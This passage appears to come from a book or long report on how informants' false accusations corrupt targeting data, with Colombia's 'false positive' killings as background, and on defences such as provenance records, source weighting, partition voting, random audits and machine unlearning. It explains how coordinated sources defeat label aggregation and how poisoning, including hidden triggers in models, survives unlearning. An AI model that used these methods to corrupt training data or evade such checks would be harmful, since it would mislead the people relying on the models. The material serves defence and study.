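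The tribunal's running national register stood at 7,961 victims for 1990 to 2016 on 19 November 2026, up from 7,837 in April, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). The tribunal had formally determined far fewer cases by June, 2,374, as El País' *De 2.374 falsos positivos determinados por la JEP* (2026) reports. An earlier count for 2002 to 2008 alone, mostly under Uribe's government, was 6,402. Uribe objected in April that the longer period includes years when he wasn't president (Panza, 2026).

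The Jesuit organisation's careful records contain 1,513 victims from 1988 to 2011, less than a fifth of the tribunal's total, so even people who were looking for false labels missed most of them. Many came to light only when the incentives changed. Soldiers who admit what they did can avoid prison, while those who deny it risk up to 20 years, according to Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026). *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) reports that the tribunal's president told reporters that those most responsible were confessing to killings nobody had ever investigated. The incentives also give soldiers a stake in what they tell the tribunal, so it has reason to check their confessions against other evidence.

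### Patrols that follow earlier records

False labels can also persist when every later record is true. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to tell police where to patrol. In its simplest model, one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day, chosen at random in proportion to their records. If A has six records and B has two, the officer has a 75% chance of going to A. If the officer finds a crime there, A gets another record, while any crime in B goes unrecorded that day.

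Suppose crime is equally common in both places, but A gets three-quarters of the patrols. A then produces, on average, three-quarters of the new records, so the records don't even out. Chance can shift A's share of the records early on, but the share then settles at a value that doesn't depend on the true crime rate. That value is a random draw from a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of records at the start.

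The same model applies if the neighbourhoods are replaced by two villages with equally many insurgents, and informants supply the first records. If each village starts with two true records, either is equally likely to end up with most of the patrols. If the trader and her relatives add four false reports about the first village, it has a 94% chance of getting most of the patrols for good, even if the soldiers make no mistakes afterwards. They find real insurgents in the village they keep visiting, and an analyst who checked the new records would find them all correct.

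If the villages' rates differ, the loop can eventually overcome the lies, but it then goes too far. Ensign and colleagues show that with rates of 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the place with 11%. How long this takes depends heavily on the gap between the rates. Suppose the falsely accused village again starts with six records against two, but has the lower rate. If records grew at exactly their average pace, the other village would catch up after about 140 patrols with rates of 5% and 15%, but only after nearly seven million with rates of 10% and 11%.

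Even this slow correction requires patrols to record an insurgent only when they find one. If soldiers killed someone on every visit and recorded each dead man as an insurgent, both villages would have a recorded rate of 100%, and the model would rate them equally dangerous. The first eight records would then determine where the patrols went, even if all the real insurgents lived in the other village.

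Police also record crimes that residents report, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. They simulated drug crime in two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, one of which should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the program learnt only from what patrols discovered, that neighbourhood ended up with all the patrols. When residents' reports are given equal weight, the paper's formula puts its share at about 60%.

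Honest reports can therefore undo an early lie. If the two villages are equally dangerous and their residents keep reporting insurgents accurately, the patrols will gradually return to an even split, whatever was in the first records. But if informants keep sending three reports about the first village for every one about the second, the same formula gives the first village three-quarters of the patrols. The soldiers' own discoveries don't correct that share at all, because the reports determine where the soldiers look.

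Ensign and colleagues propose a simple repair. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police should throw away 90% of the incidents that patrols discover there, and only 10% of those discovered in the other area. In the Oakland simulations, this brought the patrols close to the true crime rates. But the repair discounts only what patrols discover. The model assumes that residents' reports match real crime, so it would count the trader's reports in full. Ensign and colleagues do not discuss informants, but they acknowledge that their solutions might stop working if reports don't match real crime.

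Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer sent to a randomly chosen neighbourhood each day would learn the true crime rates. Random audits of labels rely on the same principle. Such audits would work for an army only if soldiers who found no insurgents could return and record that.

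## Detecting an informant who misreports

Suppose soldiers do return and record what they found, and over several years an army learns the truth about 30 people whom a grain merchant has accused. Twenty were strangers to him, and he was right about 18 of them. The other ten were rival merchants, and he was right about two. His overall accuracy is 67%, which looks like that of a decent source who makes mistakes. If the officer splits the record by whether the merchant had a stake in the accusation, it shows 90% accuracy for strangers and 20% for rivals.

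### How much ten cases can show

Ten cases are enough to show that the merchant's reports on rivals are less accurate than his other reports, but not how inaccurate they are. If his ten mistakes had fallen at random among the 30 reports, the chance of eight or more landing on rivals would have been about 1 in 3,400. But his long-run accuracy about rivals could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

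Most informants will give the army fewer than ten cases. If the merchant had accused only three rivals and been right about one, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. An army that tested 300 honest informants with records like this might wrongly suspect about 20 of them. It would suspect even more if it split each record by trade, clan, debts and old lawsuits and looked for the worst result.

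An informant with no grudge can also show a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose he names half of the insurgents in any group and 1% of everyone else. In a group where 10% are insurgents, about 85% of the people he names will be insurgents. Among merchants, where only 0.5% are, about 20% will be. That is nearly the same gap as before, although he treats everyone alike. It is fairer to compare his reports with other informants' reports about the same merchants. If people with no business in the market are right about 80% of the merchants they name and he is right about 20%, rivalry becomes a much better explanation.

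For this test, the army needs to know how each informant was connected to each person he named. Business licences, land registers and court files may show shared trades, disputed fields and divorces. In a war zone, only neighbours know much of this, and they may have interests of their own. The officer also has to record the connection before anyone knows whether the report is true. If he looks for a quarrel only after a report turns out to be false, he will probably find one, because quarrels between people or their relatives are common in a small town.

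The recorded outcomes also have to be accurate. If the army discovered only 5% of its mistakes, as in the air strikes example, the merchant's record would show about 96% accuracy for rivals and 99.5% for strangers, and the gap would be easy to miss.

When informants have made only one or two reports each, the army can pool their reports. Suppose it checks 200 reports about business rivals, each from a different informant, and finds 80 of them true. That puts the accuracy of such reports at about 40%, give or take seven points. An officer would then know how far to trust these reports in general, but not which informants were honest.

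### Comparing informants when nobody knows the truth

An army that has checked hardly any reports can still compare informants with one another. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when the true answers are unavailable. The method starts with a rough guess about each case, usually the majority's answer. It treats these guesses as true and estimates how often each informant errs. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the guesses, giving more weight to informants who seem accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

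In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly shortened, the steps are

$$\theta_m^{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}, \qquad p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m^{z_{im}k}.$$

Here $z_{im}$ is informant $m$'s answer about person $i$, and $p_i(k)$ is the current probability that the person's true class is $k$. The share of people in class $k$ is $\pi_k$, which the method also updates each round. The estimated chance that informant $m$ answers $j$ when the true class is $k$ is $\theta_m^{jk}$.

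Suppose the current estimates are that a tenth of the people are insurgents, that the bus driver names 80% of insurgents and 5% of others, and that the schoolteacher names 50% of insurgents and 10% of others. The driver accuses a man whom the teacher calls innocent. The odds that he is an insurgent are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} \times \frac{0.50}{0.90} \approx 0.99,$$

or about 50%. In the next round, the driver gets half the credit for a correct accusation and half the blame for a false one.

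Dawid and Skene's method works well when informants make their mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes simulations with twelve labellers, two of them adversarial, whose errors depended on the true answer. With three labels per product, the method recovered 88% of the true labels, while majority vote recovered 79%.

Informants who coordinate their answers can defeat this method. Suppose the driver, the fuel trader and the trader's brother each say yes or no about the same 100 people. The driver is right about 90 of them. The trader and her brother agree on all their answers beforehand and are right about 60. They always outvote the driver, so the starting guesses match their answers. The first step compares each informant's answers with those guesses, so it rates the pair as perfect. If the driver's mistakes are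 unrelated to theirs, he agrees with them about only 58 people, and the first step rates him at 58%. The second step gives all the weight to the pair, and the guesses and ratings stay the same after that.

| Informant | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 90% | 58% |
| Trader | 60% | 100% |
| Brother | 60% | 100% |

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that informants err independently. Two independent informants who are each wrong 40% of the time would disagree about 48 people in 100. If independent informants never disagree, either both are always right or both are always wrong.

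The pair don't have to lie often, either. Suppose all three truthfully agree about 95 people, and the pair then falsely accuse five rivals whom the driver calls innocent. The method will classify the five as insurgents whom the driver missed. It gives each informant one set of error rates for everybody, so, like an overall track record, it can miss informants who are usually truthful but lie about particular people.

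Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found a similar failure in real data, although the informants were 13 AI programs answering exam questions. Six of them used the same weak model and tended to make the same mistakes. Majority vote got 62% of the questions right, while Dawid and Skene's method got 50% and ranked the weak group as the most reliable. The method beat majority vote when simulated programs erred independently, so the shared mistakes probably caused the failure.

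Counting each group of allies as roughly one vote raised accuracy on the exam questions to about 72%. But when Berti-Equille varied the mix of programs, this method usually reduced accuracy if the largest group was also the best one. Neither of two statistics could distinguish a good group from a bad one without checked answers. An officer has the same problem when five villagers accuse one man, because they could be conspiring or they could all have seen him with a rifle.

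Looking for informants who share mistakes doesn't solve this, because somebody first has to know which answers are mistakes. If the allies are a majority, the method treats their answers as true, so they seem to have made no mistakes.

Knowing every informant's true accuracy isn't enough to judge which answer is right if their answers are correlated. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an invented example with three labellers, two of whom usually agree. In one case where those two disagree, a calculation that uses everyone's correct error rates but assumes independence gives one answer a 97% probability. Allowing for the correlation lowers that to 4%. The paper also proves that in some situations adding more labellers never eliminates the error.

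A more basic problem for an army is that Dawid and Skene's method needs several informants to report on the same people, but usually only one person has accused a given suspect. The other informants' silence doesn't help much, because they may never have met the suspect.

Dawson and Polikar found a way to compare labellers who had labelled different images. They trained a separate model of each labeller, used it to predict how that labeller would have labelled everyone else's images, and compared the predictions. The method needs many labels from each person and assumes that each labeller gets a random share of the cases. That assumption fails for informants, because they choose whom to report.

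### When most informants are dishonest

Nobody can pick out an honest minority from the reports alone. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that dishonest raters could give answers with exactly the same pattern as the honest ones, but with the items shuffled. If two clans of equal size accuse each other equally consistently, their reports look the same except that the names are swapped. To tell which clan is honest, somebody has to find out the truth about a few of the accused.

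Steinhardt and his coauthors prove that checking a limited number of items can be enough, even if most raters are dishonest and fully coordinated. In their model, raters score randomly assigned items, and a manager wants to find the best ones. Honest raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large group. If 30% of raters are honest, at most three separate groups can be that large. The manager judges some random items and keeps the group whose ratings are closest to the manager's own.

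Let $\alpha$ be the share of honest raters and $\beta$ the share of items the manager wants. With 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the true best, provided that each rater scores roughly

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}$$

items and the manager judges roughly

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Neither the number of trusted judgments nor the number of reviews each rater must score grows with the size of the crowd. Suppose a website with equal numbers of raters and reviews wants to find the better half of its reviews, 40% of its raters are honest, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The theorem leaves out a constant factor. If that factor were 1, the site would need about 160 trusted judgments, whether it had a million reviews or a billion, and each rater would have to score about 20,000 reviews. Steinhardt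 and colleagues think their bound on the raters' work could probably be improved.

A rare class requires far more trusted judgments. For the task of finding 50 insurgents among 10,000 people, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and the same share of honest raters, the second formula gives about 170,000 trusted judgments, 17 times the number of people in the district. Random checks rarely land on an insurgent, so they provide little evidence about which raters can recognize one. The guarantee would also allow five innocent people among the 50 chosen, and the trader's competitor could be one of them.

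Random assignment also matters because it stops liars from all rating the one item they care about. The fuel trader, however, picks her own target and may be the only person who reports on him. The theorem also requires honest raters to make independent errors, and honest villagers won't do that if they have all heard the same rumour.

The general idea of using a few checks to find the honest group is more useful to an army than the theorem. Suppose two factions disagree about many people, and one faction is right in 90% of these disagreements. If the army checked five of the disputed people at random, there is a 99% chance that the better faction would be right about most of them. Berti-Equille's results also suggest that a few checks help a lot. Picking the program that was most accurate on 20 checked questions got about 80% of the exam questions right. An army couldn't rely on its best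 informant in the same way, because even that informant knows only one neighbourhood. Checks also can't identify an honest group if both factions lie about each other.

### Retraining without one source

Engineers can also remove all the labels from one source, retrain the model and see whose scores change. This method, called leave-one-source-out testing, doesn't require verified facts or a second report about anyone.

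If 14 people drop below the threshold when the engineers remove one informant's labels, the army is about to act against those 14 because of one man's word. This makes the test a good way to decide what to check first. It doesn't show that he lied, because removing the labels of an honest informant who was the only person to report a real cell would have the same effect.

This test removes one informant's cases at a time, so it can miss informants who work together. In the village where informants falsely accused five people, six of the 20 villagers had the label "insurgent", so the score was 30%, above the 25% threshold. Suppose five friends each made one of the false accusations. If the engineers remove any one friend's case, the score falls to 5/19, or 26%, and everyone stays flagged, so they might conclude that none of the friends mattered. If they remove all five cases together, the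 score falls to 1/15, or about 7%.

The engineers should therefore test families and business partners as groups. They can't test every combination, since 200 informants make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

They also have to remove everything else that depends on the source's claims. The trader's report may have become an input to the model or a reason to log her competitor's calls, or it may have been recorded as the army's own "confirmation." At Guantánamo, a test that excluded Basardah's statements would have required finding every file that used them. The test would have been impossible with the Phoenix database, because its listed fields didn't identify individual informers.

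Retraining a simple model on data about 10,000 people usually takes seconds, so an army could test 200 sources in an afternoon. Testing sources is harder with large models, partly because their training involves random choices that can change the scores even when the data stay the same. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of a small language model. To average out the randomness, the researchers trained 2,550 models.

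Influence functions are a cheaper substitute. From the finished model, they estimate how a score would change if one training case counted slightly less, and they extend this to removing the case completely. For a model trained on $n$ cases, the estimated change in a score $f$ from removing case $z$ is

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

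Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the model's settings and $\ell$ measures how badly the model fits a case. The last factor gives the direction in which the settings would move if the case were removed. $H$ measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the settings, and the first factor converts the movement into a change in the score.

Engineers usually estimate the effect of a whole source by adding up the estimates for its labels. In the village, the formula gives 3.5 percentage points for each false accusation, or 17.5 for all five, so removing them should leave a score of 12.5%. Retraining without them gives about 7%. The sum is too small because removing an accusation lowers the score more once the others are gone.

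*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this is a general weakness. The standard method estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its individual cases, so it can't capture how those cases interact when the model is actually retrained. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that even the effect of retraining without a single case, which the method is meant to estimate, is highly sensitive to randomness in training.

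Engineers can test the estimates by choosing a few groups of cases, retraining the model without each group and comparing the results with the predictions. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) does this with random groups, retraining several times for each. Random groups may be too easy a test for an army, because allied informants' lies tend to resemble one another. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) instead uses correlated groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data.

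A sensible compromise for a large model is to use influence functions to shortlist sources, then retrain without each of them, one at a time. The shortlist may still miss a family whose members each supplied one lie, so the engineers should add families to the list even when their estimated influence is small.

### Predicting how a source will behave

Another approach is to train a model on data about the informants. Wekesa and Korir (2025), in *Enhancing intelligence source performance management through two-stage stochastic programming and machine learning*, trained programs to sort human sources into four classes, "cooperative", "deceptive", "coerced" and "uncertain". The programs used facts such as how often a source completed tasks, how late the reports were, how well they matched other sources' reports and how much the handler trusted the source. Two programs each classified 98% of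 the test cases correctly.

Real records are secret, so Wekesa and Korir generated 5,000 records of fictitious sources and assigned the classes themselves. The 98% therefore measures how well the programs recovered a pattern in invented data. None of the outcome labels came from an independent investigation of whether a source had lied. Other programs predicted scores for reliability and deception, which were also invented. The reported 17% saving in costs from assigning tasks according to the predictions rests on invented data too. Wekesa and Korir acknowledge that the values rested on assumptions and say that the system needs testing on field data before anyone uses it.

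The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds. About three-quarters of the sources were "uncertain", so a program that always gave that answer would have been right about 75% of the time. Only 14 of the 5,000 sources were "cooperative", and three of those were in the test data. One program identified one of the three. The other identified all three but also labeled four other sources cooperative.

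With real data, the label "deceptive" would often come from the handler, whose trust in the source is also an input, so the model could end up using the handler's opinion to predict that same opinion. The system also gives each source one overall description and has no information about whom the source accused, so it would average the grain merchant's lies about rivals with his accurate reports about strangers. The trader's corroboration score would go up if her brother repeated her stories.

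A lie detector wouldn't need a long record of an informant's past reports. In the article *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, cites a system that used facial movements and gaze to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. If it were right 90% of the time and 5% of reports were lies, only about a third of the reports it flagged would be lies. Some of the others would come from honest people who were frightened. The system could also miss a false accusation passed on by a go-between who had come to believe it.

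AI could also help informants lie. Mulligan warns that an informant could give a language model real names, details of an organisation and his own earlier reports, and get back a plausible false story. His allies could use the same tool to tell matching stories in different words, which would make their reports look more independent.

### When informants' identities are secret

Engineers can retrain a model without an informant's reports if he has a permanent code number, even if they don't know his name. Every agency must use the same number for him. If a man reports to the police under one number and to the army under another, he will look like two independent sources, and removing the reports filed under one number will leave the others in the data. Anonymous tips have no number, but engineers can remove all of them together and see which people are flagged only because of them.

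Splitting a record by stake is harder, because someone has to know who both the informant and the person reported are. The unit that runs the informants could compare them and tell the engineers only whether the informant has a stake. Even that could expose a source. If only two people in the street sell fuel, calling the informant a "business rival" of one identifies the other. It would be safer for the unit to do the whole test itself and pass on only how much weight to give the report.

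The unit also has to find out what stake the informant has. Mulligan suggests watching informants with drones to confirm where they work and whom they meet, which might reveal some alliances and rivalries. But this would mean spying on people who are risking their lives to help, and a drone over an informant's house could expose him.

For a paid informant with dozens of independently checked reports, the best of these tests is probably to compare his accuracy when he has a stake in the outcome with his accuracy when he doesn't, because this can reveal selective lying. Dawid and Skene's method is a poor fit for most armies because they have few overlapping reports and many sources who are allied with one another. Retraining the model without a source's or family's reports requires the least information, only a record of who supplied what and some idea of who is related to whom.

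None of these methods could show that the fuel trader's report was false, because she has accused only one man. But if the engineers removed the five accusations made by her, her brother and their friends, the scores of men with habits like her competitor's would drop back below the threshold. An officer who saw that before ordering a raid would know that the case against all these men depended on one small group of people, and he could send someone else to check.

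## Training and data safeguards

Engineers can test a model without the fuel trader's labels only if the database shows which labels came from her. Safeguards that limit or remove a source's influence therefore depend on provenance, the record of who supplied each piece of data, when, and on what basis.

### Keeping the source attached to each label

Good provenance in the competitor's record might show that an officer entered the label "insurgent" in May because source 4471 said she had seen the competitor hand over money. It might also show that the label "confirmed insurgent", entered in August, was based on source 4471 too. Anyone who read both entries would know that they relied on the same woman. If the army stopped trusting her, engineers could find everything she had supplied.

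Security agencies already recommend this kind of record. Guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) includes provenance tracking and digital signatures among good practices for AI data. *AI Data Security*, a notice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the NSA and the FBI among the bodies that released the guidance.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) describes a system in which the publisher of a dataset signs a description of it, so that whoever trains a model on the dataset can check that nobody has altered it since. This would catch a clerk who changed "4471" to another number but, like other integrity checks, would miss the trader's lie.

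Provenance is also useful after a model has given a wrong answer. *Poison Forensics* (2021) traces the wrong answer to the training examples that caused it, and investigators can then use provenance logs to find the people who supplied them. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, proposes using provenance as a defence against poisoning in general.

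Keeping these records takes officers' time and can endanger informants, even when code numbers replace names. The records can also list only a go-between who was paid to pass on a report, and omit the person whose grudge was behind it.

### Giving doubtful sources less weight

Once every label has a recorded source, engineers can give less weight to labels from doubtful sources. In the village of 20, informants falsely accused five people and raised the score from 5% to 30%. If each of those accusations counts as half a record, the village has 3.5 recorded insurgents among 17.5 records, and its score is 20%, below the army's threshold of 25%.

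This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the informants could get past it by making seven false accusations instead of five. It also discounts accurate reports. If six villagers really were insurgents and the same informants had reported all six, the score would be 3/17, or 18%, and the army would flag nobody.

Weights taken from flawed source grades can be worse than no weights at all. Suppose the army gives full weight to sources graded A and a fifth of that to new ones. The five friends who made the accusations have earned As with true tips about smugglers. The village's one real insurgent is known from captured documents, which also get full weight. The only person who has vouched for the other 14 villagers is a nurse who has just started talking to the army. The village's score is then

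$$\frac{1+5}{1+5+14 \times 0.2} \approx 68\%,$$

more than twice what it would be if every label counted equally. The weights have multiplied the effect of the lies by silencing the one honest witness.

Engineers can avoid grades by calculating the weights from data. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small dataset that the engineers trust. For each source $i$ they calculate a discrepancy $d_i$. This is the largest gap, over all the rules the model could learn, between a rule's error rate on the source's data and its error rate on the trusted data. They then choose weights $\alpha_i$, which add up to 1, to make this as small as possible:

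$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of records from source $i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many records, so that the model doesn't rely on one small source that happens to match. The engineers set the balance, $\lambda$, by testing on the trusted data.

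In one set of experiments, Konstantinov and Lampert tested their method on a trusted group of 500 animal pictures and 59 other groups of the same size, some of which they had corrupted. With 50 of the 59 groups corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on all the pictures in 468 of 510 comparisons, and significantly better than training on only the trusted pictures in 442. It was never significantly worse than either. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as training on the trusted pictures alone. The gains were smaller when the sources had real differences instead of deliberate corruption. In classifying reviews of 957 Amazon products, the method had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 31.2% for training on all the reviews equally.

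An army couldn't apply this method directly to informants, because an informant doesn't report on a random sample of people. Suppose 0.5% of the people in a district are insurgents, and an informant correctly names ten of them. The rule "nobody is an insurgent" is wrong about all ten but about only 0.5% of the district. That gap of 99.5 points is nearly the largest possible, so the method would rate a perfectly accurate informant as unreliable. The army would have to compare his reports about particular people with what investigators found out about the same people.

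A single weight also can't describe an informant whose accusations are reliable but whose silence means little. The bus driver named half of the armed group's members and 1% of everyone else. Perantoni and Bruzzone (2025), in *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks*, handle this by estimating a table of error rates for each source, in their case outdated maps and other unreliable labels for satellite images. Suppose the model currently gives a man a 10% chance of being a member. The chance that the driver would name him is

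$$0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 5.9\%.$$

During training, the program compares this 5.9%, instead of the 10%, with what the driver said, so it doesn't treat the driver's silence as proof of innocence.

Perantoni and Bruzzone estimate the tables by training a rough model on a small set of reliable labels and comparing its predictions with each source's labels. They assume that a source makes the same kinds of mistakes about everyone in a class, so their tables would not capture the driver's grudge against his one enemy.

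### Limiting what any one source can change

The army can also limit each source's influence without judging who is honest. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. It assigns each record to a part by a fixed calculation from the record itself, such as adding up the brightness of a picture's pixels, so changing one record can't move any of the others. Adding or removing a record affects only one model and so changes at most one vote.

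In their version, though, an informant who told 20 lies could affect many models. If the records were split at random into 25 parts, her lies would end up in about 14 of them on average. An army would do better to assign whole sources, so that everything from source 4471 goes to the same part. She could then change at most one vote, however many reports she made.

Suppose 25 models vote on whether to flag the competitor, and 17 say no and 8 say yes. Each bad source can at most turn one "no" into a "yes", which narrows the gap by two. The number of bad sources that cannot change the result is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

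$$\left\lfloor \frac{17-8}{2} \right\rfloor = 4.$$

Four bad sources could change the 17 to 8 vote to 13 to 12, and he would still be safe. A fifth could reverse the result by making it 12 to 13. The guarantee also covers lies already in the vote. If four of the sources behind the 17 to 8 vote were lying, removing their lies would not change the result.

The vote can still be wrong. If 17 models flag a man because officers everywhere distrust people who drive at night, the result is false but stable, because no four sources are responsible for it.

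Five friends who each tell one lie could defeat the guarantee, but only if they landed in five different parts, all among the 17 that had voted "no". If the army assigned informants at random and kept the assignments secret, this would happen about 8% of the time. With ten friends, enough of them would probably land in the right parts. The army could limit a family or a group of business partners to a single vote by putting them all in one part, but it would first have to know about their ties. In a district with two large clans, this could put half of the informants in one part, and their honest reports would also share a single vote.

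The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this loss using 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. They also tried a second version, to defend against attackers who can change only labels, in which every model trains on all the photographs but only the labels from its own part of the data.

| What each model sees | Number of models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test pictures withstand |
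|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own part | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Only its own part | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| Only its own part | 1,000 | 45% | none, because most answers were wrong |
| All pictures, its own part's labels | 50 | 91% | 25 |
| All pictures, its own part's labels | 250 | 90% | 124 |
| All pictures, its own part's labels | 1,000 | 89% | 392 |

The two halves of the table use slightly different counts of changes, because changing a label in the first version counts as removing one record and adding another. The second version still did far better, since a program can learn a lot about what photographs have in common without labels.

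An army has records on thousands of unlabelled people, which the second version can use, but that version assumes that everything except the labels is trustworthy. If "named by a source" is one of the facts recorded about the competitor, the trader's report reaches all 25 models at once. The odd-looking phone calls that analysts logged only because she had named him also reach all 25.

There are also too few known insurgents to divide among many models. With 50 known insurgents and 25 parts, each model would have about two examples, and most of the models would probably classify everyone as innocent. This would protect the competitor but miss the insurgents. If a model needed ten examples to be useful, the army could divide the data into only five parts, and even a unanimous vote would withstand only two bad sources.

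Designs other than partition voting may not do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture holds and the models inside it learn from as few examples as possible. An older defence by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues is equivalent to flipping labels at random many times and taking the consensus. Levine and Feizi report that, on handwritten digits, it got fewer than 60% right and most of its answers could not withstand 200 changed labels. Their own second version withstood over 600 changes for at least half of the digits, with 93% accuracy or better.

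### Checking people chosen at random

Weighting requires some labels that nobody with a stake has influenced. The best way to get them is to investigate people chosen at random, whether or not anyone has reported them, as tax authorities do when they audit a random sample of returns. Audited labels are labels that investigators produce this way, independently of any informant.

The welfare office's records overstated single mothers' errors because neighbours mostly reported single mothers. The office could check the claims of 1,000 single mothers and 1,000 other claimants, all chosen at random. If the true error rate is 10% in both groups, each group's measured rate will probably fall within two percentage points of 10%, which would expose the distortion. The office could then use these 2,000 cases to test and correct its model.

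Small groups need extra attention. If neighbours had falsely accused five people in a village of 20, a random audit of 500 out of 10,000 claimants would have only a 23% chance of including any of the five. Checking eight randomly chosen villagers would raise the chance to 95%. The office should therefore check more people in groups that the model scores highly, then adjust the figures to account for the extra checks.

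Engineers might train the model on all the labels and then fine-tune it by training it a little more on the audited ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) shows why this can fail in a simple linear model with fewer trusted (here, audited) cases than features. Fine-tuning makes the smallest change that fits the trusted cases, so it can leave false patterns in place when those cases contain no evidence about them. In that setting, it works better to use the trusted cases to decide how much weight to give each of the other records. The proof covers only this idealised model, but the warning is relevant to any agency that can afford only a few hundred audits.

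Even in the welfare example, about 1,800 people with correct claims would have to go through an investigation. Investigators also have to work without seeing tips or risk scores, because expecting fraud may bias their findings. If they question neighbours, an interested informant can influence the result again. Bank statements and payslips are safer evidence, although they won't show cash income.

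An army can hardly do the same. If 0.5% of adults are insurgents, soldiers would have to investigate about 200 people, on average, to find one. To collect 50 audited examples of insurgents, they would have to investigate the district's entire adult population of 10,000. Searching that many homes would endanger the soldiers and would probably create new insurgents. The searches might not identify the insurgents either, since there is no payslip to prove membership of an armed group. Attacking people at random would be monstrous, and it would not provide the missing labels, because killing someone does not establish whether they were an insurgent.

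In a more modest audit, a separate team could reinvestigate a random sample of names from a target list before anyone acts on it, without seeing the informants' reports. If the team found no independent support for 30 names out of 100, commanders would know that much of the list depended on informants. Some of those 30 might still be insurgents, and the audit would not identify insurgents missing from the list. It would also take time, which people under pressure to produce targets may not want to give.

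### Removing a discredited source's labels

If an audit or a confession shows that a source has been lying, the army can delete that source's labels and retrain the model from scratch. Partition voting reduces the computation this takes, because all of the source's labels are in one part of the data and engineers have to retrain only the model trained on that part.

Finding all the bad labels is difficult. If the engineers remove only four of the five false accusations in the village, the score falls to 2/16, or 12.5%, instead of about 7%, which is still low enough to put everyone below the threshold. But the village's model is easier to repair than many larger models. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. When the researchers retrained without 80% of the manipulated examples, the remaining 20% were enough to preserve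 the harm.

Retraining can therefore teach a new model the same false information, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) also point out in *Potion*. One alternative to retraining in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* removed a hidden trigger even when the researchers had identified only 10% of the bad examples. But it failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes, which is closer to what an informant does.

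Retraining a large model may take weeks and cost a great deal of money, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model. They call this machine unlearning. One method is to train the model a little more on the good data, in the hope that it will forget the rest. Other methods adjust the model to fit the bad examples less well, or give those examples random labels and train the model briefly on them.

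Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data, gave each method the exact list of poisoned examples, and allowed it up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. No method removed the poison completely.

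In one test, the poison lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Training a little more on the good data raised it to 87.7%, but retraining from scratch with the same amount of computing gave 89.2%. The extra training did little or nothing against poison that targeted particular pictures, although it kept overall accuracy high. Pushing the model away from the bad examples worked somewhat better on those pictures, but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more training than the methods allowed.

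Later results look more encouraging at first. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, De Santana and Cordeiro (2026) trained a model on 310,000 photographs of food, about a fifth of them mislabelled. The model got 71.3% of test pictures right, and retraining without the mislabelled photographs raised this to 74.2%. Giving those photographs random labels and then training the model briefly raised it to 73.1% and took 41 minutes, compared with 422 for retraining.

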